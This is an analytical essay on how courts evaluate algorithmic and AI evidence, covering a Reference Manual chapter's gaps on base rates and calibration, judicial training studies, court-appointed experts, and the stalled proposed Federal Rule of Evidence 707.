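When Baker and Hobart wrote the chapter, they knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI, so they worked through the factors themselves. They advise judges to apply the factors to each AI application separately, because a good result for one face recognition program is not evidence about another.

They point out that a party could test the sensors, the training data, the algorithm or the whole system, but they don't say which to choose. If the dispute is about a decision on one person, the court usually needs a test of the whole system at the threshold in use, because that is what flagged the person.

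Baker and Hobart's example for peer review is a Stanford algorithm that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays. Other scientists discovered that it gave higher scores to X-rays taken with portable machines. Hospitals use these machines in patients' rooms, and people in hospital are more likely to have a lung disease. More test images from the same hospitals would probably not have exposed this shortcut, because it works there too. Baker and Hobart doubt that a peer review is credible unless the reviewers can see the algorithm, its weights and its data. By that standard, a vendor's statement that a journal has published its study is weak evidence.

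Error rates get one short paragraph, which has questions for judges to ask: whether the rate would differ for the local population, and what kinds of bias might affect it. The PSA's results in Vermont raised the first question. The paragraph doesn't cover the threshold or which total the vendor divided by to calculate the rate.

The discussion of general acceptance confuses whether a method is reliable with whether people approve of its use. Baker and Hobart observe that many engineers accept face recognition while privacy advocates do not. But the Daubert factor concerns whether scientists consider a method reliable, and a privacy advocate may object to a system because it works.

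They are sceptical of litigants who argue that trade secrecy prevents them from showing an algorithm even to the court, an argument they report the government made in *Loomis*. They cite an Idaho statute that opens all records used to build or validate a pretrial risk tool to public inspection, and bars the tool's builders and users from claiming trade secrecy against a defendant's request for evidence.

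### What the questions miss

The chapter omits calibration, base rates and positive predictive value. Suppose a judge puts all its questions to the welfare agency whose tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. The agency truthfully answers that the false negative rate is 10%, the false positive rate is 5%, and the tool was tested on local claims. The judge has no reason to ask how common fraud is, and so never learns that about 85% of the people flagged are honest.

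Baker and Hobart also say little about the conflict between fairness measures. In a footnote, they report ProPublica's finding about COMPAS and add that the company contested it, but they do not explain that each side's figures supported its claim. In the main text, they call it "a matter of debate" whether an algorithm can be fair to everyone. People can debate which measure matters most, but the impossibility results are theorems. They warn that reducing one form of bias may introduce another, but a judge could easily mistake this for an engineering fault that a better vendor would fix.

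They also tell judges to ask whether error rates differ between groups, but not whether a score means the same thing in each group (calibration). A judge who had learned about only one of these measures would probably side with the party that relied on it, ProPublica for error rates or Northpointe for calibration, without knowing that there was another side.

The chapter describes more detailed and layered algorithms as generally more accurate but harder to explain, without mentioning that this is disputed. Garrett and Rudin argue that it is wrong for criminal justice, where simple models can do at least as well.

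### The FBI's 86%

Baker and Hobart describe one figure, 86% for the FBI's face recognition system, in three ways. In their survey of AI uses, it is how often the system finds the right person when a search returns a list of fifty possible matches. In the discussion of reliability, it is a "match rate (confidence threshold)" for an image compared with at least fifty photographs from state licence databases. In the glossary, it means that the AI has "86% confidence" that the match is one of the fifty.

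The survey's version of the figure is closest to the source. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported it as a detection rate, or sensitivity: when the person was in the database, the FBI's tests included him in a list of 50 candidates 86% of the time. A confidence threshold, by contrast, sets how similar two faces must be before the software reports them. The tests used the FBI's own photographs. GAO criticised the FBI for not checking the accuracy of the state systems it also searched, and for not measuring how often its own system returned the wrong people.

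Suppose police search for 1,000 suspects, of whom 600 are in the database. The right face will be on about 516 of the lists (86% of 600), not the 860 that the glossary's wording implies. The lists contain 50,000 faces altogether, so only about 1% of the faces are correct matches. A juror who heard that the system had "86% confidence" could easily take that as the probability that the defendant is the person police were looking for.

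Baker and Hobart warn several times that such a search produces only possible matches, and that the right person may not be among them. They also report that the system is most accurate when it offers a range of matches. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the police more innocent people to investigate.

### Whether anyone can test a recidivism tool

Baker and Hobart argue that a medical test can be checked against a fact, such as whether a patient has a tumour. They write that a tool for predicting crime "cannot be tested with the same degree of scientific or evidence-based meaning", because there is no certain result, there is no control group, and prison may itself change how a person behaves.

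The last reason is a good one because it adds to the selective labels problem. Arrest is also a poorer measure of crime than a biopsy is of cancer.

The other two reasons are weaker. No single outcome can show whether a 30% risk score was right, but an analyst can check calibration, which the chapter omits, across everyone with that score. The consultants who tested PATTERN calculated its error rates in the usual way. Neither check needs a control group. Researchers do need one, like the one in the Dane County trial, to find out whether using a tool improves decisions.

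The contrast with medicine is also overstated. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had to define sepsis partly by what doctors had ordered, so whether a patient counted as having sepsis depended on human decisions too.

A judge who believed the chapter on this point might excuse a vendor from producing a validation study, reasoning that no meaningful study is possible. Another might exclude every risk tool for the same reason. Baker and Hobart probably want neither outcome, because elsewhere they tell courts to ask whether a risk tool's false positive and false negative rates are known and how they are changing.

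### Other texts for courts

The statistics guide by Kaye and Stern, in the same book, covers much of what the AI guide lacks. It explains Bayes' rule, confidence intervals and why a test can be 99.5% accurate and still give its user very little information. But the statistics guide begins on page 463 and the AI guide on page 1481, according to the table of contents reproduced in Schachtman Law's *A New Year, A New Reference Manual*, and Baker and Hobart never refer readers to the statistics guide. Adding a cross-reference and one worked example with a base rate to the AI guide would fix the worst gap with very little effort.

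Lawyers are learning from the AI guide too, and their objections are mostly what judges rule on. Dellefave (2026), a litigator, summarises the chapter's section on admissibility for other practitioners. He advises opponents of AI evidence to demand the training data and to challenge any mismatch between the people in the data and the people in the case. He calls error rates "another minefield", but the only danger he describes is testing on the wrong population, so a lawyer who followed his advice would not ask for the positive predictive value either.

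The *Science Bench Book for Judges* (2020) is a shorter text for state judges. Its statistics chapter, *Introduction to Statistical Thinking of Judges* (Blagg, 2019), starts from questions that courts face, such as whether a suspect's shoe left a print or whether a company's hiring is discriminatory. Its main theme is uncertainty, which judges need to understand before they can interpret a confidence interval.

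British institutions have written separate primers on statistics. The Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy wrote *Statistics and Probability for Advocates* for barristers, and the Royal Society and the Royal Society of Edinburgh produced *The Use of Statistics in Legal Proceedings* for judges. Both cover the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake a reader of the American AI guide is most likely to make when interpreting a flag. But they discuss statistical evidence in general, so readers have to work out how the lessons apply to a risk score.

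UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers an online course on AI and the rule of law and has issued guidelines for courts that use AI. These focus on human rights and responsible use, including human oversight and transparency. They can help a court write a policy on chatbots, but a judge would need other material to check a vendor's error rates.

### Evidence that teaching changes decisions

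None of these texts comes with evidence that judges who read it decide cases better. In the survey by Garrett and colleagues, judges' training was not associated with how reliable they thought forensic methods were. The best evidence about the effects of teaching comes from economics.

From 1976, the legal scholar Henry Manne ran an intensive two-week economics course that almost half of US federal judges eventually attended. *Ideas Have Consequences*, by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares judges' decisions before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured weaker enforcement of competition law, and imposed more and longer prison sentences.

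The judges chose whether and when to attend, so some may already have been changing their minds. But comparing judges with their own earlier decisions removes many of the differences between those who like economics and those who don't. The study cannot show whether the later rulings were better, because there is no independent record of the right outcome in a competition case. It does suggest that a short course can change how judges rule for years, even in areas with no obvious link to the lessons.

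Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Chen avoided self-selection by randomly assigning some of Pakistan's deputy ministers, who are senior civil servants, to training in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to distinguish cause from coincidence. The trained officials became more willing to pay for evidence from randomised trials and more likely to act on it when choosing a policy.

This result is encouraging for regulators, whose staff have jobs similar to those of the officials in the trial. It is less direct evidence for judges, who cannot commission a study and must rely on what the parties bring. The course also taught the officials about cause and effect rather than error rates. And the trial measured whether they came to value the kind of evidence the course recommended, not whether they could find the flaw in a bad study.

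### Who writes the lessons

Business and conservative foundations helped to pay for Manne's course. Its teachers included distinguished economists, and much of what they taught was standard. But if a course can change prison sentences and rulings against agencies, its funders have a reason to care which parts of a subject judges hear about. The same applies to courses on statistics. A vendor could sponsor an accurate lecture on calibration, and a civil liberties group could sponsor an equally accurate one on false positive rates. Judges would leave the two lectures with opposite opinions of COMPAS.

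Publicly funded teaching can draw political opposition, as the Manual's chapter on climate science did. On 29 January 2026, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter immediately. E&E News' *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints* puts their number at 27 and reports that some had also asked lawmakers to investigate the Center and potentially end its funding. On 6 February the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence that it had omitted the chapter (Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026)). Green Building Law Update's *Climate Change Chapter Omitted from Federal Courts Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026) notes that neither her letter nor the footnote recording the omission gave a reason.

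The National Academies kept the chapter on their website for another six months. Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that they removed it in August, after President Trump had threatened their funding. According to a statement quoted in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, the review that followed was about how the Academies produced the chapter, "not about the validity of climate science".

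Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, responded to the early criticism by saying that scientists, judges and staff of both institutions had reviewed the chapter and that it met the same standards as every other one (Mogensen, in *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*). The American Geophysical Union objected in *Ignoring Science Weakens Court Decisions* that judges now had fewer tools for understanding climate disputes.

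The most specific criticism comes from Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. He alleges that over 40% of the text in the sections linking extreme weather to climate change came from a 2020 article led by Michael Burger, a lawyer affiliated with a firm that represents cities and counties suing oil companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because Wentz and Horton co-wrote the article with Burger and may have reused their own work. A judge hearing one of those lawsuits would still want to know about the connection to the firm.

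Withdrawing the whole chapter without an explanation was a poor way to deal with a possible conflict of interest. A judge who had already read it cannot tell which passages, if any, were wrong. The Center could have invited a critic to respond in print and published corrections, and the AI guide would benefit from both. A judge and three anonymous reviewers commented on the guide, but a named statistician would probably have caught the error in the 86% figure.

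### A curriculum

The evidence supports teaching judges and officials a short list of skills, though researchers have tested few of them on judges and none in disputes about an algorithmic decision tool.

| What to teach | Evidence for teaching it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Turning percentages into counts of people | German jurists and law students did far better with counts | Whether judges can learn to convert the figures themselves |
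| Asking how common the outcome is and what share of flags are right | About 40% of US magistrate judges badly overestimated the chance of negligence in the falling barrel problem | Whether teaching this changes rulings |
| Finding flaws in a validation study | Judges with scientific training rated a confounded study lower, but missed two other flaws | Whether training caused the difference, and whether it would help with algorithms |
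| Calibration and the conflict between fairness measures | The theorems, and adults' average score of 53% on questions about one hiring rule | Whether judges understand either idea before or after teaching |
| Noticing whose outcomes nobody observed | Errors that researchers found in tests of bail and welfare tools | Whether judges can learn to spot the gap |
| Recognising when a question needs an expert | None | All of it |

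Courses should begin with the first two rows, because they take little time and address the most common mistake. Teachers should use exercises rather than lectures alone. In the German experiment, solving one case with counts did not help people solve the next one when it was given in percentages. A class could take a vendor's real brochure, rebuild the two-by-two table from it, and list the missing numbers.

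Regulators' staff need more training than judges do. Someone who supervises hiring tools should be able to recalculate the impact ratio, the false positive rate for each group and the confidence intervals from an applicant list. They also need practice on data from a tool whose faults the teacher already knows.

Judicial colleges could cheaply test whether this training works. If a course has more applicants than places, the college can choose by lottery who attends in spring and who waits until autumn, and give both groups the same test in summer. Suppose 40% of untrained judges can correctly answer a question about flagged claimants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%, the college would need about 200 judges in total, not many more than the 164 whom Garrett and colleagues surveyed at National Judicial College courses. Half of the validation reports in the test should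 be sound, because otherwise a course that taught judges to reject every report would look like a success.

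## Court-appointed experts and the rules on expert proof

Even a well-trained judge will come across validation reports that she cannot assess alone. In US courts, the experts who could help usually work for one of the parties and, as Krafka and colleagues found, may become its advocates. Judges can also seek their own expert advice, but they seldom do. Since 2025, the federal judiciary has been debating how to handle AI output that a party offers without calling an expert.

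### Where a court can get its own advice

| | Who chooses | Who pays | Can the parties question the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706 | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | The parties, in shares the judge sets, or public funds in criminal cases | Yes, before trial and in court |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually the parties | Often not, because the adviser gives no evidence |
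| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | The parties, or the fund they are fighting over | They can object to the master's findings, and the judge decides |
| Experts heard together, as in Australia | Each party | Each party, at least at first | Yes, and the experts can question each other |
| Court expert in France or Germany | The judge, often after hearing the parties | The parties advance the money, and the loser usually bears the cost | Yes, in writing or at a hearing |

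Rule 706 protects the parties better than the other American options. The court-appointed expert must tell the parties the findings, and any party may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine the expert in court. The parties can still call their own experts.

A technical adviser is more like a tutor, explaining ideas to the judge without testifying. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), a federal appeals court let a trial judge use one in a dispute over whether a skills test for teachers discriminated against minority candidates. The majority saw no sign that the judge had treated the adviser as a source of evidence. A dissenting judge wanted more safeguards, with good reason. An adviser who taught a judge about calibration but not about error rates could determine the outcome of a case like the COMPAS dispute without either side finding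 out.

A special master takes over part of the judge's work, such as hearing technical evidence and proposing findings. New Jersey's highest court used one in *State v. Chun* (2008) to examine the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. Consultants for the two sides reviewed its source code and found an error that could affect the result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The court accepted the device in general but ordered the error corrected. The master was a retired judge rather than an engineer, so the technical knowledge still came from the parties' experts.

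Australian courts often hear the parties' experts together, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet and write down where they agree and differ. They then give evidence side by side, with the judge leading the discussion. This helps the court learn what the disagreement is about, though it doesn't provide a neutral expert. For example, two statisticians arguing over a bail tool might accept the same four counts and differ only on whether defendants in Kentucky resemble defendants in Vermont.

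In much of continental Europe, the court usually appoints the expert. A French judge normally chooses from a list that the court of appeal keeps, and the expert must respond to the parties' written comments. The judge does not have to follow the expert's opinion.

### How seldom American judges appoint experts

Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges for a 1993 report, *Court-Appointed Experts*. Only about 20% had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and more than half of those had done so just once. Most judges still thought such an expert could sometimes be useful.

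The judges gave several reasons. Many thought appointing an expert was an extraordinary step and had seen few cases that called for one. The parties rarely suggested it, and judges often noticed the need too close to trial. Judges also had trouble finding suitable experts, and paying them when one side was poor. Some did not want to interfere with the parties' control of their own evidence.

Around the end of the 1990s, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began a project called Court Appointed Scientific Experts. It searched for independent scientists when judges asked for them, so judges did not have to telephone universities themselves. But a judge had to notice the need early enough to ask, and someone still had to pay the expert.

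Courts appoint experts to examine algorithmic decision tools even more rarely. In the clearest example, the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Vienna court's expert did not test the score. No US court seems to have appointed a neutral expert to validate a machine-learned tool that scores people.

The nearest American equivalent came from a settlement. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating through the software that chose who saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people an advertiser wanted to reach and those who saw the advertisement. The two sides then picked a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check whether the system met agreed targets. The settlement specified the measure in advance, so Guidehouse did not have to decide what fairness meant.

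### The breast-implant panel

The best-known American appointment of experts by a court came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. By the mid-1990s, many thousands of women had sued the makers, claiming that the implants had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer, in Alabama, was managing the federal cases before trial. In 1996 he set up a group to find candidates and then appointed four scientists under Rule 706, one each from immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology.

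The panel reported in late 1998 and found no good evidence that the implants caused these diseases. The parties then questioned the scientists on video, so courts around the country could use the recordings instead of calling the scientists to every trial. The work took more than two years and cost roughly $800,000, which the federal judiciary paid.

The report strengthened the companies' position in the remaining cases, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reached much the same conclusion in 1999. But the panel's effect is hard to measure, because large studies had already cast doubt on the claims, and Dow Corning, one of the biggest manufacturers, had agreed to settle for about $3 billion months before the panel reported.

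A panel on an algorithm would have a harder job in one respect, because a risk score can work in one state and fail in another, and its developer can change it. Whether silicone causes a disease does not depend on place or time. The practice of recording the panel's testimony would be easier to copy, because many courts may be using the same version of a tool.

### Neutrality, cost and deference

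The panel also showed that a court-appointed expert may not be neutral. The women's lawyers discovered that one of the four scientists had financial dealings with implant companies while he served on the panel. Pointer refused to remove him. Judges can reduce this risk by asking experts to declare all their interests, and asking again during the work.

An honest expert with no financial stake may still prefer one fairness measure, and that preference could bias a report on a tool like COMPAS. The best protection is for the expert to report both calibration and error rates and leave the choice between them to the judge, who has to make it on legal grounds anyway.

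Cost is a more serious objection in small cases. A $100,000 study is hard to justify if it only settles whether one claimant should have lost her housing benefit. If 1,000 claimants are challenging the same tool, though, the study costs $100 per claimant, and it may replace many separate reports from rival experts.

The hardest objection to answer is that judges may simply do what the expert says. Cecil and Willging found that the outcome almost always agreed with the court-appointed expert's advice. The judges may have deferred too much, or the experts may usually have been right, and the survey cannot show which. But a judge who cannot follow the statistics has to trust someone, and trusting a person whom neither side pays to win seems safer than trusting the more confident of two hired experts. A narrow question also helps, because an expert asked for the false positive rate in each group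 has less room to decide the case than one asked whether the tool is fair.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill

A judge can appoint an expert to help with disputed evidence, but the rules do not always require the party offering the evidence to call one. An expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, under which the judge checks that the method is reliable. But if a police officer runs a photograph through face recognition software and testifies that it matched the defendant, the officer has only operated the software and gives no expert opinion. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that testimony, as Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

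Other rules do little to fill the gap. To authenticate the match, the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the software produced it. Judges can exclude evidence if its risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but they must generally assume the evidence is true when judging that value. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, describes these weaknesses in a memo in the committee's agenda book (2026).

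Capra also cites cases in which judges dealt firmly with AI because they could question an expert about it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The New York court gave Copilot the same request more than once, got a different figure each time, and did not trust the expert's calculations. If a party in a federal court offered a chatbot's figure through an office clerk rather than an expert, the judge might have no clear rule for asking the same questions.

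In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as digital thermometers.

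Like the other federal evidence rules, Rule 707 would not have applied at bail or sentencing hearings. It would have mattered when someone offered a score or a match at trial as proof of a fact, such as an agency offering a fraud flag as evidence that a claimant had lied.

### Fifty-nine comments

The committee received 59 written comments on the rule. By Capra's count, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The figure of more than 70 in the committee's agenda probably includes the 15 comments on an unrelated amendment.

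The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered far too much. Lawyers said it would include emails, spreadsheets, trucking logs and their own letters to the committee. Capra replied that the rule covered only output equivalent to expert opinion, and none of these are. He was right about the text, but if so many lawyers misread it, some judges probably would too. The New York City Bar Association suggested a clearer line between machines that measure something and machines that draw inferences. A thermometer is an example of the first kind, and a risk score used to infer how a person will behave is an example of the second.

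According to Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, it would make AI evidence harder to admit, because courts could already admit such evidence without an expert and the rule would add a test of reliability. But many lawyers thought the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit, since it described how to admit it without an expert.

Other critics opposed borrowing Rule 702's standards at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology argued that an AI system's reliability depends on different factors than the reliability of a person's opinion, such as good training data. Capra answered that the same software would then face one standard when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. His answer is convincing because Rule 702's requirement of sufficient data can also cover training data.

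The Justice Department preferred no rule, saying that the problem lay mostly in the future and that there were only a handful of anecdotal cases. Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing AI analysis introduced through police witnesses who could not explain it. Of the commenters who addressed timing, 24 thought a rule was needed now and 12 thought it was too early. Neither side had good data, because judges seldom write an opinion about a match they admit without objection. Defence lawyers are the most likely to notice such cases, but they have an interest in stricter rules, just as prosecutors have an interest in looser ones.

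The department also warned that hearings would focus on a tool rather than on one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect many later cases and parties might litigate strategically. A vendor could indeed settle cases in which its product looks weak and defend it only where the evidence is good. But courts would also not have to examine the same product from scratch in every case.

### The redraft and the delay

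The committee considered three revised versions on 7 May 2026. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge admitted the evidence. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. Members preferred a compromise under which admissibility "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the judge may rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances".

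The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition still covers software that adds up PSA points. The redraft also drops the exemption for simple instruments, requires advance notice to the other side, and excludes facts that courts accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

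Roth read the word "provide" as allowing an expert to submit a written statement to the judge, as sometimes happens in Daubert hearings, instead of appearing before the jury. The jurors might then see the match and hear from the officer but not from the expert. The committee's draft note suggests telling jurors that AI output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable because it came from a machine. This advice is sensible, but like the cautions in *Loomis*, it does not include the machine's error rate.

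The committee did not advance the redraft, but decided unanimously to discuss it with technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) gave 15 October 2026 as the date of the committee's discussion. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the discussion's purpose as deciding whether the rule and a companion draft on deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. The committee does not seem to have published its conclusions. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee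 has agreed that the changes in the redraft are large enough to need another round of public comment if it is revived.

Another proposal, from Jeffrey Bellin, would treat AI statements as hearsay (abstract in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and Bellin would extend that rule, with its exceptions, to what an AI system told them. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach would stop an officer from simply reporting a chatbot's conclusion. Judges would still need to decide which outputs deserve an exception, and for a risk score they would again have to consider error rates.

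Ontario is working on its own rules for AI-generated evidence in civil cases. The province's rules committee reportedly expected to have a text in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

### Can test results replace an expert?

The three versions of the redraft differ mainly on whether good test results can replace a person who explains the system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the committee that they cannot, because a lay witness does not know how the software works and nobody can question a document. The documents also often come from the company that sells the software, or from others who want to stay on good terms with the government.

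Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue, in an article that Capra summarises, that *Daubert* requires judges to assess how a method reaches its results, not just whether the results are right. One of their examples is an image classifier that correctly separated huskies from wolves, but did so by the snow in the background and not by the animals themselves. Jurs and DeVito would therefore exclude evidence from systems whose reasoning nobody can trace.

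Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney disagree. They would accept a black box if independent tests showed that it worked, since testing and error rates are Daubert factors. They borrow a comparison from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether a passenger should trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but comes with no explanation. Feigenson and Carney add that no such tests of generative AI seemed to exist when they wrote in 2025.

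In the husky example, an expert might have found the shortcut by examining the system, but a test on photographs of huskies on grass would also have found it, so the example does not settle the argument. Tests reveal a shortcut only if they include cases where it would fail, and a reviewer has to understand the system a little to think of those cases.

An explanation also doesn't show how often a system is wrong, as the PSA's poor results in Vermont illustrate. The aircraft comparison has a weakness too, because a hundred safe flights over the sea are weaker evidence that the next flight will be safe if it is over mountains.

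Even honestly reported test results need interpreting. Suppose a benefits agency goes to court with an independent study of its fraud tool. The researchers tested the tool on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims from the agency's own files, and it flagged 450 of the fraudulent claims and 25 of the honest ones.

| | Test claims | Ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
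| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 25 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 15% |

The study is independent, uses the right agency's data and shows low error rates. A judge could easily decide that it meets the standard in the committee's note, under which "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" would be enough. The judge might then let the jury hear that the tool's flags were right 95% of the time in tests. Someone has to point out that fraud is 50 times as common among the test claims as among ordinary ones.

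A validation study can therefore replace an engineer who explains the software more easily than it can replace a statistician who explains the study. The redraft calls for an expert "to explain how the system" reliably produced the evidence, and a developer's employee could meet that requirement by describing the training process without mentioning how common fraud is. The committee's note is better because it covers whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer evaluated it, and whether the other side had access to it. Adding the base rate and the threshold to that list would help more than a longer explanation of the software.

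The note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. Judges should usually exclude their output, it says, unless an expert shows how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. The note as a whole therefore seems to let test results replace an expert for an explainable tool but not for a black box. This exception may help few people, because a party with an explainable tool should have little trouble finding someone to explain it.

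Even excellent tests don't show whether someone used the system properly in a particular case and within the limits for which it was tested. Robert Thies, a lawyer who commented on the rule, proposed that judges ask separately about validation, transparency and operation, and this question falls under operation. A face recognition program may be very accurate on passport photographs, but an officer may have given it a blurred image from a car park. Whoever ran the search can testify about the image. Working out how blur affects the error rate requires test results on blurred images. If there are none, the court needs an expert who knows that.

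Requiring an expert every time would also cost prosecutors and agencies money, and a defendant who wanted to offer AI output in his own favour would have to find and pay an expert too. Judges could lower the cost by appointing one statistician under Rule 706 to examine a widely used tool, recording the questioning as Pointer did, and letting later courts use the recording. The judge's order would need to specify the version, threshold and population the expert examined, so that later courts can tell whether the findings apply to their cases.
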